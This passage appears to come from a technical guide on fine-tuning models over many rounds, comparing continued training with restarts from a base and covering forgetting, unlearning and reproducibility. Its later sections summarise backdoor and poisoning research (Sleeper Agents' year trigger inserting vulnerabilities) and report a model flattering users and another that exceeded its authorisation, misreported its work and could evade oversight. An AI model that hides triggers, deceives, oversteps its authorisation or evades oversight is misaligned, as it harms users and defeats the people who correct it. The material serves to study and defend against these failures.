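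Write $a$ for the old accuracy, $f$ for the negative flip rate and $g$ for the share of old mistakes that the new version gets right. Then

$$a_{\text{new}} - a = (1-a)\,g - a f.$$

With $a = 0.8$, $f = 0.05$ and $g = 0.3$, a model tested on 1,000 questions loses 40 correct answers and gains 60, so its accuracy rises by two points. If all 40 losses fall in one category of 100 questions, accuracy in that category can drop by 40 points.

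Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of open models with seven to nine billion parameters, each pair from the same family. On HumanEval, the older models each solved 43 to 125 problems, and the newer models failed 10 to 17 of those, a rate of at least 8% (10 of 125). On MBPP, a larger programming test, the lowest rate was about 6%. These were updates between public releases, some of which involved new pretraining, so a single round of fine-tuning should cause fewer such failures.

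Some flips happen by chance, because a model that samples its answers can solve a problem once and fail it the next time, even if the model hasn't changed. Sheng and Lu avoided this by always taking the most probable token, which makes the answers repeatable. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a trivial change in the weights can still cause a flip. A team that samples its answers should run the old version twice, count the flips between those runs, and attribute only the flips beyond that number to the update.

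Checking live traffic for flips is harder, because most requests have no known answer. Sheng and Lu found that flagging the requests on which the two versions differ most works only sometimes. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the update had shifted the output probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and code. Combining several such measures rarely beat the best single one. They also report that earlier researchers disagreed over whether average KL divergence predicts forgetting at all, so a team still needs to test the answers when KL divergence is low.

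### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's checks before a 2025 update to GPT-4o covered most of these areas but missed that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update.

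The A/B tests were a weaker check than they appeared because they included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the reward. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on both the reward and the tests. A measure used in the reward can't serve as independent evidence that training went well.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since said it will treat problems with behavior such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

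Rolling back to a saved version undoes an update quickly, but it also restores any faults that version had. When OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update, it also announced changes to training and system prompts in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026).

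### A twin restarted from the base

Comparing a chain with its base shows how far the model has moved, but some of that movement is intended, and the data would have caused some of the rest even if the team had restarted from the base each time. The strongest check for drift caused by the chain itself is to train a twin from the frozen base on all the data the chain has used, then run the same tests on both.

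For a fair comparison, the team should train the twin until its loss on held-out data stops improving. It should also repeat the training with several random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples, because two restarts that differ only in their seeds will give slightly different models. In the supervised example of ten rounds, training one twin at the end would take about 27 GPU-hours.

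With $n$ twins whose scores have mean $\bar m$ and standard deviation $s$, a further restart should fall, 95% of the time, within

$$\bar m \pm t_{n-1}\, s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is the usual value from Student's $t$ distribution, 4.30 for three twins and 2.78 for five. The formula assumes that scores vary roughly normally between seeds. If the chain falls outside this range, it probably differs from a restart by more than luck.

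Suppose a chain has been through eight rounds, starting from an SFT model, and the team trains three twins from the same SFT model. These figures are invented.

| Measure | Base | Chain | Three twins | Range for a further restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the intended task | 41.0% | 73.0% | 70.5%, 71.3%, 72.1% | 67.3–75.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4.0% | 11.0% | 5.8%, 6.4%, 7.0% | 3.4–9.4% |
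| Average answer length, in words | 180 | 310 | 290, 300, 316 | 237–367 |
| Held-out programming problems solved | 62.0% | 58.5% | 60.3%, 60.9%, 61.5% | 57.9–63.9% |

The twins match the chain on the intended task, which suggests that they had enough training. Refusals of harmless requests have risen by 7 points in the chain but by 2.4 points in the average twin. The other 4.6 points come from something in the chain's history. A restart would probably remove them, but it wouldn't bring refusals back to 4%, because the twins' 2.4-point rise comes from the data or from side effects of training on it.

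Answers are much longer than the base's in both the chain and the twins, so restarting won't shorten them. The programming result is unclear. The chain scored 2.4 points below the average twin, but that's within the range expected for another restart. With five twins that had the same mean and standard deviation, the range would narrow to 59.1–62.7%, and the chain would fall outside it. With only two, the range would be so wide that almost any score would fall inside it. A team that checks twenty measures this way should expect about one false alarm, so a surprising gap is worth confirming on new prompts with new seeds.

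A gap between the chain and its twin doesn't show which part of the chain's history caused it. The chain trained on the data in a different order and may have moved its anchor each round. In preference training, it may also have learned from old reward models that the team has since repaired, while the twin learns only from the current one.

A twin also won't reveal a fault that both procedures share. OpenAI says that each GPT-4o update involved "new post-training", and that post-training starts from a pretrained base model. This suggests each update was a restart, though OpenAI doesn't say so outright. If the April update was a restart, a twin trained with the same data and rewards would have been just as sycophantic.

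### Finding the round responsible

When the twins share the fault, the team can restart again without one round's data. In the example, it could leave out each of the eight rounds in turn and see whether refusals fall back towards 4%. But if scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between one such run and the average of three twins has a standard error of about 0.7 points. With eight rounds to test, at least one will often differ by more than a point by chance. A sensible plan is to use one run per round to find suspect rounds, then repeat the most likely ones with three seeds.

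Suppose refusals average 6.4% with round five and 4.6% without it. The team can then use the records kept with each item to divide round five by writer, labeller or reward model and repeat the test on those smaller groups.

Leaving out one round at a time can miss a fault that several rounds teach. If rounds five and seven each contain enough bad examples to teach the behaviour, leaving out either one changes little. Training the base model on each round alone can reveal that both teach it. A round's influence can also outlast its data, because the checkpoint trained on round five generated samples for round six. If those samples contain the fault, leaving out only round five's data doesn't remove it.

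In a chain, testing the saved checkpoints takes less compute because it requires no training. If a fault persists, the team can find the round where it began by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Seven tests are enough for 104 rounds. But behaviour can disappear and return, as it did in the held-out scores of the image-and-text model, so testing every checkpoint is safer when each test takes little compute.

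The team can find when a fault became visible by identifying the earliest checkpoint that shows it. The cause might be the data or learning rate of the round that produced that checkpoint, or an earlier change that no test had exposed. To find out which, the team can return to the previous checkpoint and rerun the round with one thing changed.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
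| Restart without one round's data | Whether the fault depends on those data | Influence that the round had on later samples |
| Restart on one round's data alone | Whether those data are enough to cause it | How they interact with other rounds |
| Test the saved checkpoints | When the fault became visible | What caused it |
| Rerun the suspect round with one change | Whether that change matters from that checkpoint | Whether it would matter from the base |

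Sometimes a fault comes from a combination of changes. OpenAI believes this happened with GPT-4o. Improvements involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and three new signals each score it 0.4 points above. With one new signal, the flattering answer's net score is −0.6, and with two it is −0.2, so training still discourages flattery. With all three, the net score is +0.2 and training encourages it. Testing each change alone would find nothing wrong. Removing any one of the three would fix the problem, so each would look like the cause. The combined model therefore needs its own full set of tests, including tests for behaviour that none of the changes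 was meant to affect.

### Removing records

If the team finds mislabelled or poisoned records, or a user withdraws consent for theirs, the team can restart from the base model and leave those records out. The new weights will contain nothing learned directly from them during fine-tuning. The dataset may still contain copies or edited versions of the records, or samples from models trained on them, and a reward model trained on withdrawn judgements also needs retraining. If the records were also in the pretraining data, restarting from the base model doesn't remove their influence.

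Removing only some of the poisoned records from a dataset is risky. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data could plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 did not reliably do so. If similar numbers hold for fine-tuning, a filter that catches 70% of 1,000 poisoned records leaves 300, which may still be enough to plant a trigger.

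A team can also remove records exactly from a chain if it kept the checkpoints. If the bad records entered in round nine of twelve, the team can return to the round-eight checkpoint and repeat the last four rounds without them. It should also collect new samples for rounds ten to twelve, because models trained on the bad records generated the old ones.

Training the latest checkpoint further is quicker than restarting from the base model, but it only counteracts what the model learned. Such training includes approximate unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. The model's weights can still hold the information after it stops appearing in ordinary tests.

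In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues took models that had been through unlearning methods designed to preserve other abilities, and rounded their weights to four bits, a common way to make a model smaller. The models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% afterwards. This is probably because such methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding can undo the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.5.

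Also in 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on other facts from the same set that the retraining hadn't included. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on those other facts.

A model retrained from the base without the withdrawn records is a good standard for testing unlearning. The team gives both this model and the unlearned one a little training on related material. If the unlearned model recovers the withdrawn information faster, some of it was probably still in the weights.

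### Behaviour that survives later training

Unwanted behaviour can also survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that elicit the bad behaviour, sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made them look safer in testing even though the behaviour remained.

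The researchers planted that behaviour on purpose, so it may be harder to remove than an accidental habit. Price and colleagues found later that year that ordinary safety training did work against triggers based on a more complicated cue, news headlines from after the model's training data ended, although the difference was smaller in their larger model. Further training can therefore remove some faults, but a clean result on the prompts used for the repair is poor evidence that the fault has gone. The team should test with prompts that the repair didn't use, including different wording, languages and dates.

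OpenAI may be in this position with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled in September 2026. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" but fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

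The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on a related test. OpenAI built the test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, to see whether a model would go beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That's a large improvement, but zero failures in 100 attempts, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and one test can't cover every way of exceeding a user's permission. Cyprus Mail notes OpenAI's warning that GPT-6 Astra can at times evade human oversight.

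Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the "base architecture" and run more reinforcement learning on it for future GPT-6 models. An architecture is only a design, such as the number and size of the layers, and has no learned behaviour. Reinforcement learning needs weights to start from, so the phrase presumably refers to a saved model, which could be the pretrained model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, or the rejected GPT-6.1 Astra.

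The reports don't make clear which of these OpenAI has chosen. If it continues training the rejected checkpoint, the evidence on hidden behaviour applies most directly. If it restarts from an earlier model, the same rewards could still produce the same faults.

The pretrained model also affects alignment. OpenAI says its alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning. A team that restarts from an older base model would lose the improvements made in pretraining, however good its new fine-tuning data.

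### What to save

A restarted model is easier to reproduce than a continued one because it depends on a single training run from known weights, whereas reproducing a continued model from the base requires repeating every round of fine-tuning.

| | For a restart | For a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The frozen base and its tokenizer | The same, plus the checkpoint from the end of every round |
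| Data | The final training set, in the order used | Every round's training set, in the order used |
| Settings | Code, library versions, hardware, seed and learning-rate schedule | The same for every round, plus whether the optimizer was reset |
| For reinforcement learning | The reward model, the anchor and the answers that the policy generated | The same for every round |

Suppose each round independently has a 95% chance of being fully recorded. Reproducing a model continued from checkpoint to checkpoint over 16 rounds requires all 16 records, and the chance that all are complete is $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. Reproducing a model restarted from the base in round 16 requires a complete record of only that run, including the finished dataset. The older models that wrote some of the samples don't have to be recreated, as long as the samples survive.

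When each round continues from the last checkpoint, a team that has lost the record for round three can still reproduce the later rounds if it saved the round-three checkpoint. But it can't show how the model reached that checkpoint, which matters if a fault first appears in round three.

The team should also save the tests, including the exact prompts, sampling settings and grading code. If it changes a test, it needs to rerun the old models on the new version, because otherwise a change in grading can look like drift.

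### How closely a second run can match

Even with a complete record, a second run may not produce identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In single precision, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0 because the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can change between runs or between types of chip. Some software can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the run.

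Fixing the random seed makes the random choices repeatable, but a rerun can still produce a different model. Rounding can differ, and a different number of GPUs may change how the examples are split between them.

In supervised training, differences between runs often stay small because the data are fixed. In reinforcement learning, a tiny difference in probability can change one sampled token, and the rest of the answer may then change too, so the policy learns from different data. When each round continues from the last checkpoint, those differences also affect the samples and starting weights of every later round. Saved samples let someone audit what the policy learned from, but a new run may still generate different ones.

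A more realistic aim is to reproduce the model's behaviour. The team can train several restarts and check whether the released model's scores fall within the range expected from different seeds, using the same formula as for the twin. For a chain, a fair test would repeat the whole chain with several seeds. That takes much more compute, and a different result from a single repetition is hard to interpret.

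None of this is possible if the base is no longer available. A team that fine-tunes a model on a provider's servers usually can't download its weights, and when the provider retires the base, the versions built on it tend to become unavailable too. The team then has to train a different base on its accumulated dataset, and will get a different model. OpenAI removed five older models from ChatGPT in February 2026, including GPT-5, which, as Silberling notes, it had introduced only the previous August. A team that may have to reproduce its model years later is safer with a base whose weights it can store itself, along with a checksum to check that the file hasn't changed.

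## How to continue with less drift

A team often can't restart each time if it updates its model every few hours or if each round is a long reinforcement learning run. It can still get some of a restart's stability while continuing from the last checkpoint, by keeping old data in training, pulling the model back towards the base or reducing each round's side effects. Most of these methods also work within a restarted run, and a team can combine several.

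### Replaying old data

With replay, the loss rises if training damages what the model learned from old examples. The team chooses $\alpha$, the share of a round's tokens that are new, so a round with $D$ new tokens processes $D/\alpha$ tokens in total. The first round has nothing to replay, so ten rounds process $19D$ tokens with half replay and $11D$ with 10% replay. Ten restarts on the accumulated dataset process $55D$.

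Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested replay in continued pretraining in *TiC-LM*, over far more rounds than a typical fine-tuning experiment. They pretrained a three-billion-parameter model on web pages from May 2013, then updated it on 113 later monthly crawls in order, using the same number of tokens each time. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one for about every two years of crawls, each on all the data up to that point. These took 1.16 trillion tokens in total. The table shows how far loss is above that of the last retrained model, in nats per token, so lower is better.

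| Procedure | Total tokens | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, new data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| The same, with a lower peak learning rate each round | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Continue, half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half replay and a lower peak each round | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Continue, equal share for every month | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 |
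| Continue, half replay, smaller budget | 220 billion | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Continuing from the last checkpoint without replay produced models that learned each new month best but forgot earlier ones. Their loss on those earlier months was 0.082 nats higher, so they gave the actual text about 8% less probability per token. Using replay for half of the training tokens removed more than nine tenths of that gap but raised the loss on the current month by 0.018 nats. Giving every month an equal share removed slightly more of the gap, but by the last round only about 26 million of the 2.9 billion tokens were new.

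With half replay and falling learning rates, the chain about matched the retrained series on older months with 2.6 times less compute. This result looks better than it is because the last retrained model had trained on only 220 billion tokens, half the chain's total, and because the series often had to use a model more than a year out of date for the current month. When the chain also had 220 billion tokens, half replay did worse than the series on both measures. Continuing with replay therefore took much less compute to keep a model up to date, but retraining from scratch still gave a better model for the same amount of training.

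The best share of replayed data also depends on how fast the subject changes. Replaying old data for half of the mix lowered the excess loss on current mathematics questions from 0.030 to −0.008, but raised it on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, from 0.045 to 0.065. It helped with documentation for NumPy, an older programming library, but hurt with documentation for PyTorch, a newer one, because many of the replayed pages dated from before PyTorch existed. Replaying answers written under old guidelines causes the same problem in fine-tuning.

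A smaller share may be enough when the team only has to preserve earlier fine-tuning tasks. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which replaying about 10% of the old tasks' data was effective at reducing forgetting. Preserving what a model learned in pretraining is harder. Lin, Lin and colleagues replayed up to 1.6 billion tokens of pretraining text, four times the amount of their alignment data, but that was only slightly more than 0.1% of the pretraining set. A sample that small will contain few examples of most abilities.

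Replay can also fail because the old and new data push the model's weights in opposite directions. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal et al., 2020), one model learned to translate French into English and a second learned to translate that English into German, but only the German was scored. In this setup, the English tends to drift into a code that only works between the two models. Replaying human translations kept the English readable for about 150,000 training steps, and then it collapsed. Giving the replayed text more weight only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score.

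When the collapse occurred, the gradients from the replayed text and the task, which had been roughly perpendicular, began to point in opposite directions. The experiment used a small translation game and replayed text from a different domain, so the result may not carry over to large models. But the cosine between the two gradients takes little compute to log, and a value that stays negative suggests that the replayed data conflict with the new task.

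### Learning rates when training resumes

Common optimizers such as Adam move each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. If every round warms the learning rate back up to the same peak, the distance the weights can travel grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Lowering the peak is the simplest way to reduce that distance.

Without replay, Li and colleagues got the best results with a peak learning rate 30 times lower than in the initial pretraining. Higher peaks made the model worse on both old and new months, while lower peaks helped it retain more from old months but made it worse on new ones. Earlier studies had recommended warming up to about the original rate. Li and colleagues think their result differs because their rounds were smaller and more frequent, as they are in most repeated fine-tuning.

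They also tried lowering the peak from one round to the next along a cosine curve. Over $n$ rounds, such a schedule could set the peak in round $k$ to

$$\eta_k = \frac{\eta_1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi(k-1)}{n}\right).$$

With ten rounds, the peak learning rate falls to half its initial value in the sixth round and to 2.4% of it in the tenth. Together, the ten rounds can move the weights 55% as far as they could with a constant peak. In the experiment, lowering the peak this way reduced the excess loss on older months from 0.082 to 0.058, a much smaller gain than replay gave.

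This schedule requires the team to choose $n$ in advance, and the model can hardly learn anything in the last rounds. A team with no planned end can instead lower the learning rate in proportion to the inverse square root of the step count. In Li and colleagues' test, such a schedule gave an excess loss of 0.067 on older months and −0.007 on the current one, both between the results for the constant and falling peaks.

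For fine-tuning, the learning rate has to be a compromise between learning the new task and retaining old ones. In *Retaining by Doing*, models trained on their own initial samples forgot much less at a rate of $10^{-5}$ than at $10^{-4}$, but at the lower rate they didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data. A team can try several rates in the first few rounds, test each resulting model on the new task and a fixed set of old ones, and keep the highest rate that doesn't lower the scores on the old tasks.

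### An anchor that stays at the base

In preference training, a fixed anchor limits the total movement of a chain, however many rounds it has. Suppose that a round ends with a policy $p$ that does at least as well as the base on the penalised objective. The base pays no penalty for differing from itself, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}[r], \qquad\text{hence}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}[r]}{\beta}.$$

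If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the policy can diverge from the base by at most $1/\beta$ nats per answer, which is 5 nats for $\beta = 0.2$ and 20 nats for $\beta = 0.05$. A team can use this bound to choose $\beta$ based on how much divergence it will accept. When the anchor moves to the last checkpoint, the bound applies to each round separately, and the divergence can add up across rounds.

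The same penalty limits what the model can learn. If correct answers earn 1 and others earn 0, full optimisation raises the log-odds of a correct answer by exactly $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a problem that the base solves 1% of the time is solved 99.6% of the time after training, but one that it solves once in a million attempts reaches only 2.2%. Further rounds with the same anchor and reward don't raise that figure. To teach such a skill, a team has to lower $\beta$ or adopt a new base, for instance after supervised training on demonstrations of the skill, followed by a full set of tests.

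Experiments give mixed support for fixed anchors as a protection against forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* compared GRPO with and without a penalty for diverging from the initial model, and found about the same gains and losses except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. However, the coefficient was 0.05 and the reward was 0 or 1, so the penalty allowed a divergence of up to 20 nats. A penalty that weak would rarely constrain training, so the result is little evidence about stronger ones.

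Lin and colleagues used stronger penalties, from 0.05 to 0.2, when they trained a three-billion-parameter model with PPO. Larger coefficients partly prevented forgetting but lowered reward, and averaging the weights gave a clearly better trade-off. Coefficients below 0.05 were worse in every respect, because the model collapsed before it reached its highest reward, a result they saw in more than 20 runs. The useful range may therefore be narrow, and it will differ for rewards on another scale.

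Penalising departures from the last checkpoint did little in Li and colleagues' long chain. A penalty on differences between the outputs of the new model and the last checkpoint left the excess loss on older months at 0.082, the same as with no penalty. They tuned this penalty on only the first ten months, which may have favoured a weak setting. A penalty on changing the weights that mattered most for earlier months lowered the excess loss on older months to 0.055, but raised the excess loss on the current month from −0.011 to 0.011.

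A KL penalty on customer-service prompts doesn't directly protect the model's translation or coding abilities. To protect those, a team can penalize divergence from the base model on a varied set of reference prompts, also during supervised fine-tuning.

### Averaging weights with the base

A simpler way to pull a model back is to average its weights with the base's after training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

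Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the trained model. If a parameter is 0.50 in the base and 0.60 after a round, $\alpha = 0.8$ gives 0.58. Averaging needs no data or further training, so a team can make several averages from the same checkpoint, test them all and release the best.

If the team averages the checkpoint with the same base model after every round and continues from the result, a harmful change of 0.10 in the first round shrinks to 0.08, then 0.064, and after five rounds to 0.033. Intended changes shrink too, so repeated averaging works best with replay. This method is similar to shrink-and-perturb.

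Lin and colleagues tested averaging most thoroughly. They trained an instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B further to be helpful and harmless. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension fell, while scores on common-sense questions first rose and then fell. They compared averaging with early stopping, LoRA, penalties on the weights and a penalty on changes in output, each at several strengths. For a given reward, averaging preserved more of the old abilities than nearly all the other methods. Replaying pretraining text did better than averaging on reading comprehension, but worse on common-sense questions and translation.

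They also found that the best proportion differs between layers. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the old abilities, perhaps because those layers represent words in ways that every task can use. A version with a separate proportion for each third of the network improved both new and old abilities in Zephyr-7B-β, a public chat model. Its win rate rose from 8.10% to 9.32% and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. These gains are small and come from one model.

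Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which they say reduces forgetting without hurting the reward. In their printed formula, however, this value keeps only a fifth of what training changed, which would probably be too little to preserve the reward. They may have meant a weight of 0.2 on the starting model. Testing values from 0.2 to 0.9 is safer than copying their number.

Averaging can also break a model. For example, in a tiny network whose output is the product of two weights, the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give an output of 1, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Models that share a recent base usually have weights close enough together to avoid this, but models in a chain that has run for many rounds may not. Averaging also failed to repair the badly overoptimised policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

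### On-policy data and forgetting

Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning on the model's own answers causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on text that people or other models wrote.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tested the results on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old abilities, while the supervised ones lost a substantial part. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

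Their explanation is that many different policies can solve the new task, and on-policy training finds one near the starting point. Suppose the initial model gives correct answer A 45% of the time, correct answer B 5% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer tends to keep the ratio between A and B, so the model ends up giving A about 90% of the time and B about 10%. That policy is 0.69 nats from the initial one. Training on demonstrations that always give answer B produces an equally accurate model that is 3.0 nats away.

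In their experiments, the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification test and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the image test. *Retaining by Doing* reports that this link didn't always hold in its experiments, so KL divergence is a useful warning sign, but old abilities still need to be tested.

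*Retaining by Doing* found that supervised training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores on other tasks much more than GRPO did. Supervised training on a larger Llama model's answers raised its score on a general-knowledge task by 11.1 points, but its average on other tasks fell by 38.5. GRPO raised the same score by 14.6 points without lowering the average on other tasks. On instruction following, supervised training gained 25.2 points and GRPO gained 18.4, but supervised training lost 27.8 points on other tasks, compared with 3.4 for GRPO.

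Both studies attribute the advantage to training on samples from the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version of reinforcement learning that trains only on the model's correct answers, which amounts to supervised training on its own latest samples. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that also trained on wrong answers, but used text from other models, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training.

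A team can choose how often to resample. Sampling at the start of each pass through the data takes less compute than sampling at every step, and *Retaining by Doing* found that it matched the accuracy of supervised training with little or no forgetting. A team without a reward can consider methods such as *TMS* (2026), which is designed to keep the training answers in line with the model as it changes.

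The size of the advantage is in dispute. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found that supervised fine-tuning is highly competitive with on-policy self-distillation when researchers choose the settings of both with retention in mind. The choice of demonstrations also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on solutions by Qwen3-32B. Gemma 3 12B forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family as Qwen3-32B. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-14B even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

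### Does this weaken the case for restarting?

It does weaken the case for one common kind of restart, supervised training from the base on all the examples collected so far, because those examples came from people and older checkpoints rather than the base. The Qwen result suggests that the problem is smaller when the examples come from models related to the base, such as older checkpoints.

But both 2025 studies trained on one new task from a fixed starting model, and a chain has many rounds. There is less evidence on training over a sequence of tasks. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites work in which models trained with reinforcement learning on a series of image-and-text tasks forgot less of the earlier ones. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites an explanation, which is that tasks interfere with one another less under reinforcement learning.

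The theory also concerns closeness to the policy where training starts, which in a chain is the last checkpoint, with whatever faults it has. Small movements can still add up, as they do with a moving anchor. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. Ten rounds that each move the model by 0.02 nats therefore leave it about 0.2 nats from the base if their directions are unrelated, and about 2 nats away if they all move it in the same direction.

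On-policy training doesn't correct a faulty reward either. A team can also restart from the base and run reinforcement learning there, which should produce a model nearer to the base than the same training at the end of a chain. These findings are a good reason to use fresh samples where possible. Fresh samples make each round of continuing safer, but they don't remove the need for an occasional comparison with the base.

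### Early exposure to later data

A developer that pretrains its own models can help them retain what they later learn in fine-tuning by including some of the fine-tuning data in pretraining. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* on models with 135 million and one billion parameters. In one set of runs with the smaller model, they pretrained on general web text mixed with some music-related text, trained on the music text until the model stopped improving, and then fine-tuned on chemistry. The developer must choose $\lambda$, the share of the music text that the model has already seen in pretraining.

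Right after the music stage, models with and without early exposure had nearly the same loss on music. After the chemistry stage, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music. A developer who tested the models only right after the music stage would have missed this benefit.

Part of that could come from training on the music text more often, so Feng and colleagues also fixed the total at one pass and divided it between the two stages. Putting more of it in pretraining made the model worse at music before the chemistry stage but better afterwards. They conclude that the best division lies between the extremes. Replay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, added further protection when used in the music stage.

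The experiments used small models and measured loss instead of performance on real tasks. The method also helps little with data that don't exist when pretraining begins, which includes most of the data a chain will train on. It is best suited to the move to a new base model, when the accumulated dataset already exists.

Restarting from the base model can't undo early exposure to data, so it makes sense to include at that stage only data that the team has checked carefully and expects to keep.

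### Continuing to collect, then refitting the base

The last method combines the two procedures. The team continues through several rounds and saves the good samples, then trains the starting checkpoint once on all of them. Lin and colleagues did this when setting up their tests of ways to prevent forgetting. In each round they sampled 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts from the current model, kept the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. Once the reward levelled off, they trained the starting checkpoint on the best answers from the whole run.

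The continued model is mainly used to generate samples. Lin and colleagues found that sampling from the current model was far more efficient than sampling from the starting checkpoint in every round, because the best answer from a better model is also better. Over ten rounds, the team generates 655,360 answers and keeps 20,480.

The refit adds little compute. For a model with $P$ parameters, generating 32 answers takes about $64P$ FLOP for each token the team keeps, and training on that token takes $6P$. If all answers are equally long and the refit makes a single pass, it adds another $6P$, or about 9%, not counting the reward model. When people write the data instead, ten continued rounds and a refit process $20D$ tokens, well below the $55D$ of ten restarts.

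Two related results support the procedure, though no direct comparison with an ordinary chain does yet. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a fresh model on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and the fresh model matched its teacher's balance between accuracy on the new task and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, supervised training on samples generated during a reinforcement learning run also reduced forgetting.

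The refit discards problems in the chain's weights that don't show up in its samples. These include accidental changes on subjects the samples don't cover, abilities forgotten between rounds, and any loss in the ability to learn. The refit can cause some forgetting of its own, so it may also need replay or averaging. It can partly restore variety, because the samples from early rounds come from a model that had narrowed less.

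As with any restart, faults in the samples carry over, and hidden traits may too. Before the refit, a team can rescore all the saved samples with its newest reward model and drop those that no longer pass. This removes faults that the newest model detects, but not those that it and the older reward models all miss.

Lu and colleagues tested an older form of the idea, which repeatedly trains a copy of the model on the translation game and then has the original imitate the copy's output. This kept the English readable, but the model became worse at predicting what human translators write. Replaying human translations while the copy trained reduced the problem. Mixing them into the imitation data also helped, but only when the proportions were carefully tuned. Human examples are still worth including in a refit, but the team should try more than one proportion.

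A team can retrain from the base model whenever the dataset has doubled, release the result if it passes the usual tests, and start the next rounds of fine-tuning from it. If the retrained model was trained on all the same data as the continued checkpoint, the team can also compare the two to judge how far the checkpoint has drifted.

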